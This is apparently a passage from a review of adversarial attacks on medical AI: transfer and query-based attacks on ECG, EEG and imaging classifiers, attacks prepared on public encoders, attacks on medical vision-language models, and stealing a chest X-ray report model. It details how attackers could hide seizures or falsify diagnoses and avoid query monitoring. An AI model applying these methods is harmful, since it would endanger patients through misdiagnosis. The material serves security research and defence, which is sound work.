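In all of these experiments, the researchers had the target models on their own computers, where queries were free and private, and did not query a product that somebody else controlled. Lam and colleagues chose their ECG model partly because it was open-source. They give commercial cloud services as the practical setting for a label-only attack, but did not attack one.

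Based on the query limits in Grosse and colleagues' survey, an outsider could carry out an attack needing 31,564 queries against between 17% and 24% of the systems practitioners described. The same range applies to Zhang and Wu's surrogate, which needs a few thousand queries.

An attacker who uses a surrogate queries the target only to build it, and can then alter any number of recordings without contacting the target again. A label-only search needs new queries for each recording. Altering 100 ECGs with such a search would take more than three million queries at the average Lam and colleagues report. This method might be acceptable to someone who wants to falsify one valuable test, but much less so to a clinic that plans to do it every week.

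The difference matters even more for a BCI in use. Each P300 epoch in Zhang and Wu's data lasts one second, and the next command depends on it. An attacker has no time to send thousands of queries about an epoch before the model classifies it. With a surrogate, the attacker can produce a perturbation after one gradient calculation, and a universal perturbation needs no calculation during the attack.

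Zhang and Wu treat buying a BCI as a way to query it, but whether a buyer can do so depends on where the model runs and how signals enter it. Their surrogate method requires the target to classify epochs that the attacker has altered computationally, and Jiang and colleagues' synthetic signals need not resemble real EEG. No one can produce such signals by wearing the headset and thinking, so the attacker has to insert them digitally, after the electrodes and preprocessing, or reproduce them electrically at the sensor.

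If the headset sends its signal to a model on the owner's phone or computer, the owner may be able to replace the signal with other data before it reaches the model. The maker would then have no practical way to count the queries. If the model runs inside a sealed headset, the owner can still collect its outputs for their own brain signals and train a surrogate on those. The published results don't cover that attacker, because both studies added synthetic queries. Live recording is also slow. Recording 31,564 ECGs at 30 seconds each would take 11 days without a break, while a program that submitted one file a second would finish in under nine hours.

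A purchased BCI may also differ from the victim's, because many users calibrate a BCI to their own brain signals. The attacker's copy would then be calibrated to the attacker. Zhang and Wu's black-box experiment avoided this problem by using one model for everyone, and they tested it on people whose recordings had helped to train it.

When the device only collects the signal and a cloud service analyses it, buying the device gives the attacker little more than an account with that service. Chen and colleagues mention portable heart patches and household ECG monitors that may send their data to the cloud. Such a service can be easier to query than a headset if it accepts uploaded files, but its operator sees every query and can charge for queries, limit them or close the account.

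An operator who looks for label-only attacks could notice them, because they submit thousands of slightly different versions of one recording. *Query Provenance Analysis* proposes detecting attacks from the relationships between successive queries. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting how often a service analyses recordings from any one patient, but they warn that an attacker could use several accounts, and that strict limits or fees could keep out patients who need a diagnosis. A limit per patient would be awkward for a hospital that monitors someone's heart continuously. It also would not stop attacks built on a surrogate trained elsewhere, including one built from the same public encoder as the target.

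## How much an attack on medical images loses without the weights

An outsider can't normally submit scans to a hospital's AI tool and read the results, so someone attacking an imaging model often gets less feedback than someone who buys a BCI. Most black-box experiments on medical images therefore allow no queries and rely on transferring attacks from a surrogate model. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much the success of these attacks depends on what the surrogate and the target have in common.

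### Attacks on retinal photographs, X-rays and tissue slides

Bortsova and colleagues used three public collections: 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images cut from slides of lymph-node tissue. The models had to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, 14 kinds of chest abnormality, and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. After setting aside test images, the researchers split the rest of each collection in half. They trained the target on the first half and the surrogate on the same half, the second half, or part of the second half.

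All the models were convolutional networks, which find patterns by passing small filters over an image. The group used two common architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, so that the surrogate could have either the same architecture as the target or a different one. They started training some networks from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Developers of medical models often start from ImageNet weights because this usually shortens training and improves accuracy.

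The attacks were one-step FGSM and 20-step PGD. The perturbation budget ε was 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels. This was the largest change that still looked subtle to the researchers on all three kinds of image. As a control, they shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which kept the amount of noise but destroyed the pattern. On retinal photographs, FGSM perturbations lowered the average AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled versions lowered it only to 0.85.

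The table gives the target's AUC when both models learned from the same medical images, averaged over the two attacks and the two target architectures:

| Start of training | Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from ImageNet | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both from ImageNet | Surrogate with the same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both from ImageNet | Surrogate with a different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
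| Both random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random | Surrogate with the same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random | Surrogate with a different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

### The effect of shared pre-training

An AUC of 0.00 means the retinal model gave practically every healthy eye a higher disease score than every diseased one. AUC cannot go any lower, so an attacker with the weights could not have done more damage by this measure. But the attacker needed a surrogate with the same architecture, training images and ImageNet starting point.

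Bortsova and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, so their results don't show exactly how much an attacker loses without the weights in the other cases. But AUC can't fall below 0, which limits the possible loss. If an attacker with the weights could have pushed every retinal model to an AUC of 0.00, attacks between randomly initialized models did about half of that damage when the architectures matched and just over a third when they differed. Between pre-trained models, attacks did about three quarters of it even when the architectures differed.

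The attacker also has to guess correctly whether the target was pre-trained. When a randomly initialized surrogate attacked a pre-trained retinal model of the same architecture, the target's AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.80. The guess mattered less on X-rays, where the same mismatch still lowered the AUC to 0.55. Since pre-training on ImageNet is common, an attacker who assumes it will often be right.

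Pre-training could make two models alike because networks with the same architecture start from identical pre-trained weights, and because networks of any architecture may keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues think identical starting weights can't fully explain the effect, because pre-training also helped attacks transfer between different architectures. They point out that transfer increased most where pre-training improved accuracy most. Pre-training raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for retinal photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, and made no difference for slides.

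On the slides, pre-training had the opposite effect and made models harder to attack. With the same architecture, the attack left pre-trained targets with an AUC of 0.61 and randomly initialized ones with 0.41. The supplementary results from Bortsova and colleagues show the same pattern for both architectures and both attacks. If a model keeps little from ImageNet because the photographs don't help with the task, pre-training should have little effect on transfer, which doesn't explain the added resistance in the slide models.

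### Surrogates trained on other patients

An outsider may not have the images that the developer used. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues trained surrogates on the second half of each collection. All the models in this comparison started from random weights:

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
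| Same | Same as the target's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Other patients, half as many images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as the target's | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Other patients, half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate had a different architecture from the target and was trained on half as many images from other patients, the attack lowered the retinal model's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. The amount of data mattered less on slides. Demontis and colleagues found that a fifth of the data is enough to train a good surrogate, but they tested this on handwritten digits, and it does not carry over to retinal photographs.

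The retinal averages also don't show that the effect of switching to other patients' data differed between the two architectures. In Bortsova and colleagues' results for individual networks, the switch weakened the FGSM attack from one Inception-v3 to another, leaving the target with an AUC of 0.54 instead of 0.29. Between two DenseNet-121 networks, the AUC was 0.45 with or without the switch. Keeping data private may therefore protect one network much less than another.

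These experiments probably understate the difficulty for a real outsider. The "other patients" came from the same collection as the target's, with the same mix of cameras and labelling, so an attacker using another hospital's scans would face larger differences. The surrogate's training method can also matter. According to the review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, techniques such as label smoothing, which discourages a model from giving very confident answers, can make the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's.

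### Targets trained on small private collections

Many hospitals have far fewer than 40,000 labelled images, so Bortsova and colleagues trained some target models on only 3,906 retinal photographs, a tenth of the first half of the data. They attacked these models with surrogates trained on the whole second half.

The AUC of the randomly initialized retinal targets fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. The AUC of the pre-trained targets fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture, and to 0.45 when it had a different one. In this case, a shared starting point mattered far more than the attacker never having seen the hospital's images.

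That doesn't make random initialization a good defence, because a model with an AUC of 0.61 is only slightly better than guessing. No hospital would want it, and an attack has little accuracy to remove. The slides are a fairer test because a randomly initialized target trained on 14,892 slide images had a useful AUC of 0.81. The attacks reduced it only to 0.78 or 0.79. Pre-trained slide models fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when the surrogate had the same architecture. Pre-training therefore made small slide models slightly easier to attack, the reverse of what happened with the larger training set.

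X-ray models fell between the two, with pre-trained targets dropping from 0.69 to 0.58. The steep drop on retinal photographs is the strongest evidence of the risk from public starting weights, but those weights also helped most on that task.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers consider random initialization, custom architectures and less public data, as long as these don't significantly reduce performance. These measures would have made the small retinal models perform much worse.

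### Whether medical models are easier to attack

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma and colleagues, 2021) concluded from white-box tests that medical models were easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, because much smaller perturbations misled them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ma and colleagues' PGD attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on chest X-rays. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* also reports that medical images can suffer more severe attacks than natural ones.

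Bortsova and colleagues object that this conclusion may not hold for an attacker without the weights. In their tests, increasing PGD's ε from 0.02 to 0.06 lowered the average AUC of the attacked models from 0.56 to 0.34 on retinal photographs, and from 0.57 to 0.45 on X-rays. But the changes were already faintly visible on X-rays at 0.02, and became noticeable on the other images at higher values. An attacker who needed the strongest attack would risk alerting anyone who looked at the image.

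Their objection is limited, because every model in this part of the study started from random weights. In their later experiments, pre-trained retinal models fell to 0.00 or 0.24 at ε = 0.02, where the changes were almost imperceptible. Against these models, an attacker without the weights could make an attack that was both strong and subtle.

The group also didn't attack models for everyday photographs, so their results can't show whether those models or medical ones are harder to attack without the weights. They point out that a perturbation with the same ε can be more visible on one type of image than another, which makes such comparisons difficult.

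*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* compares attacks with and without the weights more directly. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked two models that identify three subtypes of kidney cancer on tissue slides. The models were a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The group used PGD and the Square attack, a score-based query attack that changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help.

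The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the same 450 image tiles:

| Budget ε | ResNet, PGD with weights | ResNet, Square without weights | Transformer, PGD with weights | Transformer, Square without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 24.0% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 54.9% | 60.9% | 55.8% |

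At the three smallest budgets, the attacker without the weights succeeded less than half as often as the attacker with them, but at the largest budget the gap nearly disappeared. This could help reconcile the two sides of the dispute. The weights are most useful when the change to the image has to be tiny, which is where white-box tests make medical models look especially fragile. An attacker without the weights can make up much of the difference by changing the image more, as long as nobody notices the change.

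How visible the changes are depends on the type of image. In Bortsova and colleagues' measurements, a standard image similarity score, on which 1 means identical, was at least 0.94 for tissue slides at ε = 0.06 but fell to 0.67 for X-rays altered with FGSM. Slides may hide noise well because they contain so much fine texture. Bortsova and colleagues judged visibility themselves and recommended a blinded study with medical experts. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a blinded observer study and found that people began to detect the changes at an ε of 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer.

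### Convolutional networks and transformers

The transformer was also much harder to attack when the attacker had the weights. At ε = 0.0015, PGD cut the ResNet's AUC on the kidney task from 0.960 to 0.429, but the transformer's only from 0.958 to 0.827. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer had consistently smaller gradients, so a small change to the image had less effect on its loss. They recommend transformers for large-scale use in pathology, although the tested model's advantage almost disappeared at ε = 0.1.

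Other medical studies disagree about how robust transformers are. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a transformer that classified skin diseases did worse under attack than two convolutional networks. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy on altered images from 27.6% to 90.0%. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) notes that some studies that found transformers more resilient used attacks developed for convolutional networks. The paper's own method, which follows the gradient of the transformer's internal representation, could make the model treat one medical image like a different one with changes a person wouldn't notice.

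For an attacker without the weights, it can be a serious obstacle if the surrogate and target come from different model families. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, trained models to recognise malaria parasites in 27,558 images of blood cells. The target was a Swin transformer, which compares patches within small windows of the image, and the surrogate was MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network. PGD with access to the weights reduced the compressed transformer's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.03. Attacks transferred from MobileNetV3 left its accuracy at 81% at ε = 0.1, more than three times that budget.

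The attacker in this experiment had two advantages, because both models were trained on the same malaria images and started from ImageNet weights. The mismatch in architecture still removed most of the attack's effect. Hasan and colleagues call this mismatch a "strong natural defense", but they tried only one small surrogate and a basic attack. Weak attacks can be misleading, as their own white-box tests show. The compressed transformer kept 68% accuracy under one-step FGSM, which suggested that compression protected it, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

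Research on everyday photographs suggests that this barrier may not last. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) presents an attack designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. With a transformer as the surrogate, it succeeded 93.6% of the time on average across targets of both types. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, about six times as much as in Bortsova and colleagues' main experiments, so its success on scans with subtler changes remains to be tested.

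An attacker can also use a transformer as the surrogate from the start. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) applied seven attacks to seven networks on four medical datasets. Attacks built on one transformer succeeded against a different transformer 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 72% to 82% between different convolutional networks. They did not test attacks between transformers and convolutional networks.

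But these figures are weak evidence about clinical models. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical tasks, so many of the wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the attack. This would explain why success hardly changed when the budget increased sixteenfold. Their most striking result was that combining several surrogates almost closed the gap with white-box attacks, but the paper describes the combined attack as using gradients from every model in a family, which would include the target.

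### Attacks confined to the diseased area

According to *LatAtk*, Ma and colleagues also found altered medical images easy to detect, because the changes spread well beyond the diseased area. The paper's attack avoids this by changing only the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and a second generates a perturbation inside the outline. This second network is trained to increase the surrogate's error, shift its attention away from the features it relied on, and preserve the texture of the image. The idea is that different models all have to use the lesion, so damage to its most important features should carry over from one model to another.

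*LatAtk* tests this on four convolutional networks, attacking each one with surrogates built from the other three. On skin photographs with seven diagnoses, the lesion attack succeeded in 57% of cases on average, against 23% for PGD. On retinal photographs with five grades of disease, the averages were 90% and 80%. When the skin models only had to separate benign from malignant lesions, the lesion attack did only slightly better than PGD, at 38% against 34%.

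The absolute success rates are probably too high, because an attack counted as successful if the target misclassified the altered image, even if it had also misclassified the original. Only the surrogate had to classify the original correctly. The skin models misclassified 9% to 13% of unaltered images, and the retinal models 13% to 18%. The paper also gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it's unclear how subtle the changes were.

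Some of the comparison figures look doubtful too. One rival method fooled ResNet-50 on exactly 57.81% of the seven-class skin images with each of three surrogates, although a transferred attack's success rate should depend on the surrogate. The experiments make it plausible that concentrating on the lesion helps an attack transfer, but they don't establish by how much. They also include no attacks on the surrogates themselves, so they can't show how close the method comes to an attack that uses the target's weights.

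### How much the surrogate and target had in common

Most of these studies made the attacker's task easier by giving the surrogate and the target the same training images, the same pre-training, or both:

| Study | Same medical training images | Both pre-trained on ImageNet | Includes white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | Varied | Varied | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
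| *LatAtk* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Curl and colleagues | No medical training | Yes | Yes |
| Ghamizi and colleagues | Mostly different | Not stated | Yes |

Ghamizi and colleagues come closest to testing an attack by a real outsider. They used chest X-ray models with the same architecture but trained on different collections, including NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert from the United States and PadChest from Spain, plus one model trained on a combination of collections. They designed a PGD attack on each model, with a budget of one brightness level out of 255, and tried it on all the others.

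The weights seemed to make almost no difference. The model trained on the NIH collection identified the most likely disease in 13.8% of images altered with its own weights, and in about 15.7% of images altered with any of the other models. For the combined model, the white-box attack was weaker, leaving 4.8% accuracy compared with about 2.4% for the transferred attacks.

These figures could mean that the attacks transferred almost perfectly between models trained at different hospitals, or that the models scored nearly as badly on unaltered images by this measure, in which case the transferred attacks did very little. Ghamizi and colleagues don't give the scores without an attack, so we can't tell which from the table. Their white-box attack also seems to have been too weak, because the models' accuracy at naming the most likely disease rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the budget increased. A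 larger budget still allows every smaller change, so a thorough search would do at least as well. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few.

Their clearer finding is that the choice of metric and test images can change which model looks safest. The NIH model was the most robust when judged only on the disease it rated most likely, with an average accuracy under attack of 15.4%. But an X-ray can show several diseases, so the researchers also measured how well each model's three most likely diseases matched the correct ones. By that measure, the combined model was best at 35.6%, and the NIH model fell behind four of the other five.

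Changing the source of the X-rays had a similar effect. Under white-box attack, the NIH model's accuracy at naming the most likely disease was 34.4% on CheXpert images but 3.3% on PadChest images. All 16 earlier X-ray studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed used a single collection, and only five went beyond white-box attacks.

The attacker's aim also mattered. In another test, the researchers steered the models towards diseases that rarely occur with the original diagnosis, since confusing two unrelated diseases is likely to do more harm than confusing two similar ones. The NIH model's accuracy was 13.8% under the ordinary white-box attack and 2.7% under this one. Testing a model only against attacks that aim for any error may therefore make it look safer than it would be against someone who wants a particular kind of misdiagnosis.

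## Whether public pre-trained models expose private ones

In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, shared ImageNet weights made retinal models much easier to attack, even though those weights came from training on everyday photographs. Developers can now start from an encoder trained on data closer to the clinical task, such as RETFound for eye images or an encoder trained on large collections of EEG. The encoder converts each image or recording into numerical features, and the developer adds a private classifier that turns them into an answer. Anyone can download the encoder, so an attacker has its weights but not the classifier's.

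The usual labels fit this attacker poorly. NIST's broad middle category, grey-box, would include them, but Zhang and Wu's scheme has no category for them.

### What the attacker is missing

Let f be the encoder and h = f(x) the features it produces from a recording x. The gradient that a white-box attacker follows then splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_h L$$

The first factor, J, measures how each feature responds to a small change in each signal sample. An attacker who has the encoder can calculate J exactly, but must estimate the second factor, the direction in which the features must move to increase the private classifier's error.

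If the developer freezes a public encoder and trains only a simple classifier on top (linear probing), the classifier is the only part of the model the attacker doesn't know. A classifier that sorts 200 features into four classes has 804 learned parameters, while an encoder may have millions. If the developer retrains the encoder together with the classifier (full fine-tuning), the encoder changes too, and the public version only approximates the private one.

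Cong and colleagues tested both arrangements on EEG. Their attacker had the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, none of which the developer had used for training. The attacker never queried the private model or saw its outputs. For a task with four imagined movements, this came to 80 four-second recordings, or a little over five minutes of EEG. Zhang and Wu's black-box attacker made about 4,600 queries for the same kind of task.

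### Class averages in place of the missing classifier

The attacker passes the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the features within each class. These averages stand in for the private classifier. For a new recording, the attacker measures how closely its features point in the same direction as each class average p, using the cosine of the angle between them, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

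$$q_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(h, p_c))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(h, p_k))}$$

The loss is −log q for the correct class. It grows as the recording's features move away from the average of their own class and towards the averages of the other classes. Every step from the signal to this loss now runs on the attacker's computer, so the attacker can calculate the gradient and apply FGSM as usual.

As an invented example, suppose the encoder produces two features, which average (3, 1) for "left hand" and (1, 3) for "right hand". A left-hand recording at (2.5, 1.5) has a similarity of 0.98 to the left-hand average and 0.76 to the right-hand one. If the attacker's change moves its features to (1.8, 2.2), the similarities become 0.85 and 0.93. The developer trained the private classifier on other recordings, but the classifier separates the same two groups of features, so its boundary probably lies between the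 two averages.

EEG features also vary a great deal between people and between attempts at the same task, and much of this variation lies along a few directions that may have little to do with the class. Cong and colleagues therefore rescale each direction according to how much it varies within a class. Twenty examples per class give unreliable estimates of that variation, so they first pull each measured variance λ part of the way towards the average variance λ̄:

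$$\tilde{\lambda} = 0.6\,\lambda + 0.4\,\bar{\lambda}$$

On recordings of imagined movements from people whose data the developer had not used, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 20.1 percentage points with the correction, compared with 13.6 with rescaling alone and 13.7 without any rescaling. An attack using an ordinary surrogate classifier trained on the same few examples lowered it by only 8.7 points.

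### Results on three EEG tasks

The main experiments used three general-purpose encoders: LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod. The private models had to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining, which of three emotions a film had produced, or whether a stretch of EEG contained a seizure. Cong and colleagues built each model twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it retrained. They tested each version on new people and on people who had supplied training data. Across the three encoders and three tasks, this made 36 combinations.

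With a budget ε of 0.1 on rescaled EEG, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 22.9 points on average, from 60.4% to 37.5%. A task-blind attack, which disturbs the encoder's features without regard to the classes, lowered it by 5.9 points. Most of the damage therefore depended on both the encoder and the small set of labelled examples.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three encoders and both kinds of test:

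| Task | Chance | Frozen encoder, clean | Frozen encoder, attacked | Retrained encoder, clean | Retrained encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four imagined movements | 25 | 48 | 11 | 53 | 34 |
| Three emotions | 33 | 59 | 29 | 68 | 54 |
| Seizure or no seizure | 50 | 64 | 36 | 70 | 61 |

Models with a frozen encoder lost 31.8 points of accuracy on average and ended below chance on all three tasks. Models with a retrained encoder lost 14.0 points. The retrained models were also more accurate before the attack (63.5% compared with 57.3%), so in these tests retraining the encoder added resistance without reducing accuracy.

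But the protection from retraining varied widely. A seizure detector built on a retrained CBraMod and tested on familiar patients fell only from 81.8% to 77.4%, or to 72.9% when the attack budget was doubled. At the other extreme, a retrained LaBraM that recognised the imagined movements of familiar people fell from 49.8% to 4.6%. A developer can't assume that retraining has changed a public model enough to protect it.

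Retraining gave no clear protection with a fourth encoder, MIRepNet, which its developers had pre-trained specifically for imagined movement. In the two tests, balanced accuracy fell by 44 and 48 points with the encoder frozen, and by 49 and 60 points with it retrained. Even the task-blind attack lowered these models' balanced accuracy by between 19 and 39 points. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pre-training preserves more task-relevant structure. If so, the public models that best suit a clinical task may also leave the products built on them most exposed to attack, although one encoder on one task is weak evidence.

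These figures come from one-step FGSM. Iterated attacks did slightly better, leaving an average of about 34% instead of 37.5%. The number of labelled examples mattered more than iteration. On imagined movements and new people, the average fall grew from 20.1 points with 20 examples per class to 30.3 with 100. With a single example per class, the falls ranged from 2 to 19 points.

Cong and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and the task-blind attack, but not with a white-box attack on the same private models, so it's unclear how much weaker the attack is without the rest of the weights. Where accuracy was already far below chance, a white-box attack couldn't have lowered it much further. The gap could be large for the retrained seizure detectors.

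### What the attacker still needs

The attacker has to alter the digital signal just before it reaches the model, as in Zhang and Wu's experiments. They also need the whole recording first, because the change to its first sample depends on later samples. Someone who controls the software that stores each four-second stretch could do this, but someone interfering with the electrodes in real time could not.

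The formula also requires the true label of every recording under attack. Zhang and Wu use the target model's prediction instead, but an attacker who can't query the target can't do this. Such an attacker could guess the class whose average is most similar to the recording. A wrong guess could make the attack fail or even push the recording towards the answer the attacker wanted to avoid. The published results therefore probably overstate what an attacker could do to someone steering a wheelchair by imagined movement.

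Knowing the label matters less to an attacker who wants one particular answer. To hide seizures, they could push every recording towards "no seizure" without knowing which ones contain a seizure. For the recordings that do, this is the same attack that Cong and colleagues tested, since there are only two classes. In their most striking seizure result, the balanced accuracy of a frozen Neuro-GPT model on new patients fell from 65.4% to 7.2%. Because balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, the model recognised at most 14.4% of the seizure recordings.

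Preprocessing is another obstacle. For the seizure data, LaBraM's pipeline kept frequencies between 0.1 and 75 Hz, while CBraMod's kept 4 to 32 Hz. Neuro-GPT's pipeline used a different sampling rate and a learned component that adapts the recording's channels to the encoder. The attack was designed on signals already preprocessed the same way as the target's. A company might filter its signals differently from the published code, and the experiments don't show how well the attack would work in that case.

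The attacker's labelled examples came from the same dataset as the target's training data, recorded with the same equipment. When the test involved familiar people, the examples came from those people too. In one experiment, Cong and colleagues instead took the examples from a single person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment and a different arrangement of channels. With 74 examples per class, balanced accuracy on imagined movements fell by 16.7 points on average. This is the best evidence that an outsider could collect suitable examples, though the attack used nearly four times as many examples as the main experiments.

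In every test by Cong and colleagues, the attacker and the target used the same encoder. An attacker may be able to guess the target's encoder, because only a few EEG encoders are well known and a company may name its base model in a paper or an advertisement. But an attacker who guesses wrong and can't query the target has no way of finding out. Testing attacks between different EEG encoders would show how much the guess matters.

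### Public image encoders and medical vision-language models

An attacker may not know the target's base model at all. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with vision-language models that describe medical images in words. The attacker can't see the target's weights, gradients or training data, and so relies on transfer, designing the image changes on four public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, and then submitting the altered images to six other models. The attack changed only areas outside the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

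The 1,000 test images included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and skin photographs. An AI judge compared each model's description of the altered image with its description of the original and scored the change from 0 to 1. Scores were high when the diagnosis changed plausibly and low when the description kept its meaning or switched to a different kind of scan.

| Target | Type | New attack | Best of five earlier attacks |
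|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.48 | 0.41 |

These are average ratings, so 0.48 doesn't mean the attack changed 48% of diagnoses. Ghosh and colleagues also combine the rating with a measure of image similarity. They call the combined score a geometric mean, but the published values are close to the product of the two numbers, so the separate ratings are easier to interpret.

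The attack had some effect on the closed models, but less than on the two open general models. Secrecy doesn't explain the pattern well, because MedVLM-R1, which isn't closed, had the lowest score of all. The attack didn't use any target's weights, so whether they were public made no direct difference. Ghosh and colleagues note that MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before answering, and suggest that this makes them more resistant.

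The results table has no row for random noise, and a language model may describe the same scan differently each time, so some of each score could come from ordinary variation. One of the earlier attacks scored only 0.07 on GPT-5, which suggests that this variation was small for that model, unless the attack mostly produced descriptions so inaccurate that the judge marked them down.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 images of each type for each of three attacks. They gave the new attack 3.94 out of 5 for how misleading the text was and 3.5 for image quality. On the image-quality scale, 3 meant that the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable, and 5 meant that the image was indistinguishable from the original. The 3.5 rating is therefore hard to reconcile with the description of the changes as imperceptible. With changes limited to 4 brightness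 levels, closer to the limit Bortsova and colleagues used, the AI judge's score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, so a hospital today would be unlikely to choose the systems that were scored. The scores also come from general assistants given a scan and a question, not from a radiology product with its own checks. But the form of the threat carries over: an attacker prepares an image on public encoders and needs no feedback from the target.

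That makes it a weaker version of the EEG attack, in which Cong and colleagues knew exactly which weights the target had started from. OpenAI and Google have not published the encoders inside their models, so any overlap with CLIP comes from similar training data and tasks. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that attacks on medical vision-language models are also feasible without the weights if the model returns scores for each possible next word. A provider can withhold those scores, but doing so does not protect against an image prepared entirely on other models.

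### Copying a model through its reports

When no suitable public model exists, an attacker may be able to train a copy of the target model on its outputs, as Raj and colleagues did with models that classify medical images. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to CheXagent, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The attacker can submit any image and read the report, but has no medical images and no access to the model's weights or word probabilities.

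The attacker starts with 500 small photographs of everyday things, such as mushrooms. CheXagent writes a chest X-ray report for each one, but the reports are repetitive and rarely mention disease, which makes them poor training material. The attacker trains a first copy of CheXagent on these reports, then uses the copy to design changes to the photographs that should produce more varied reports. A public language model supplies examples of the desired wording. CheXagent's report on an altered photograph of a mushroom described an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The attacker then trains the copy again on the new reports. The whole process takes 1,500 queries.

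The scores in the table measure how well the findings in each model's reports on real X-rays, and the relations between those findings, match the radiologist's report. MIMIC-CXR was part of CheXagent's training data, and IU X-ray is a smaller collection.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the original | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before copying | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS after copying | 15.6 | 19.4 |
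| CheXagent with a general language component, before copying | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| CheXagent with a general language component, after copying | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The copy built on IDEFICS, a general vision-language model, reached about 75% of the original's score. The other copy reached 90% and 99%, but Shen and colleagues made it from CheXagent by replacing only the medically trained language weights with ordinary ones. That attacker already had much of the target model, which contradicts the assumption that the attacker doesn't know its architecture. The IDEFICS results are a fairer measure of what an outsider could copy, and the higher figures are closer to the case of a private model built from public parts.

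Keeping patients' images private did not prevent the copying. In a separate comparison with smaller changes to the images, an attacker who started from real chest X-rays produced a worse copy than one who started from everyday photographs, scoring 7.9 against 14.1 on MIMIC-CXR. Shen and colleagues attribute this to their method, whose changes made the real X-rays less realistic. A copy trained on images of random noise learned nothing.

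A model that copies another's reports well isn't necessarily a good surrogate for attacking it. The scores compare each model with radiologists, so two models could score equally well but make different mistakes and have quite different gradients. Shen and colleagues write that an attacker could use the copy to design an attack on the original, but they didn't test this on medical images. Their method hints that it could work, because changes designed on the copy led CheXagent to write different reports. However, those changes were made to photographs of everyday objects, and the altered images didn't have to pass for X-rays.

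They tested no defences either. Existing ones typically add noise to a model's scores, which doesn't suit a system that returns a written report, and making the reports less accurate would harm patients. A limit on queries would be more practical, although a hospital that buys the tool could send 1,500 queries in ordinary use.

### When "black-box" still describes a system

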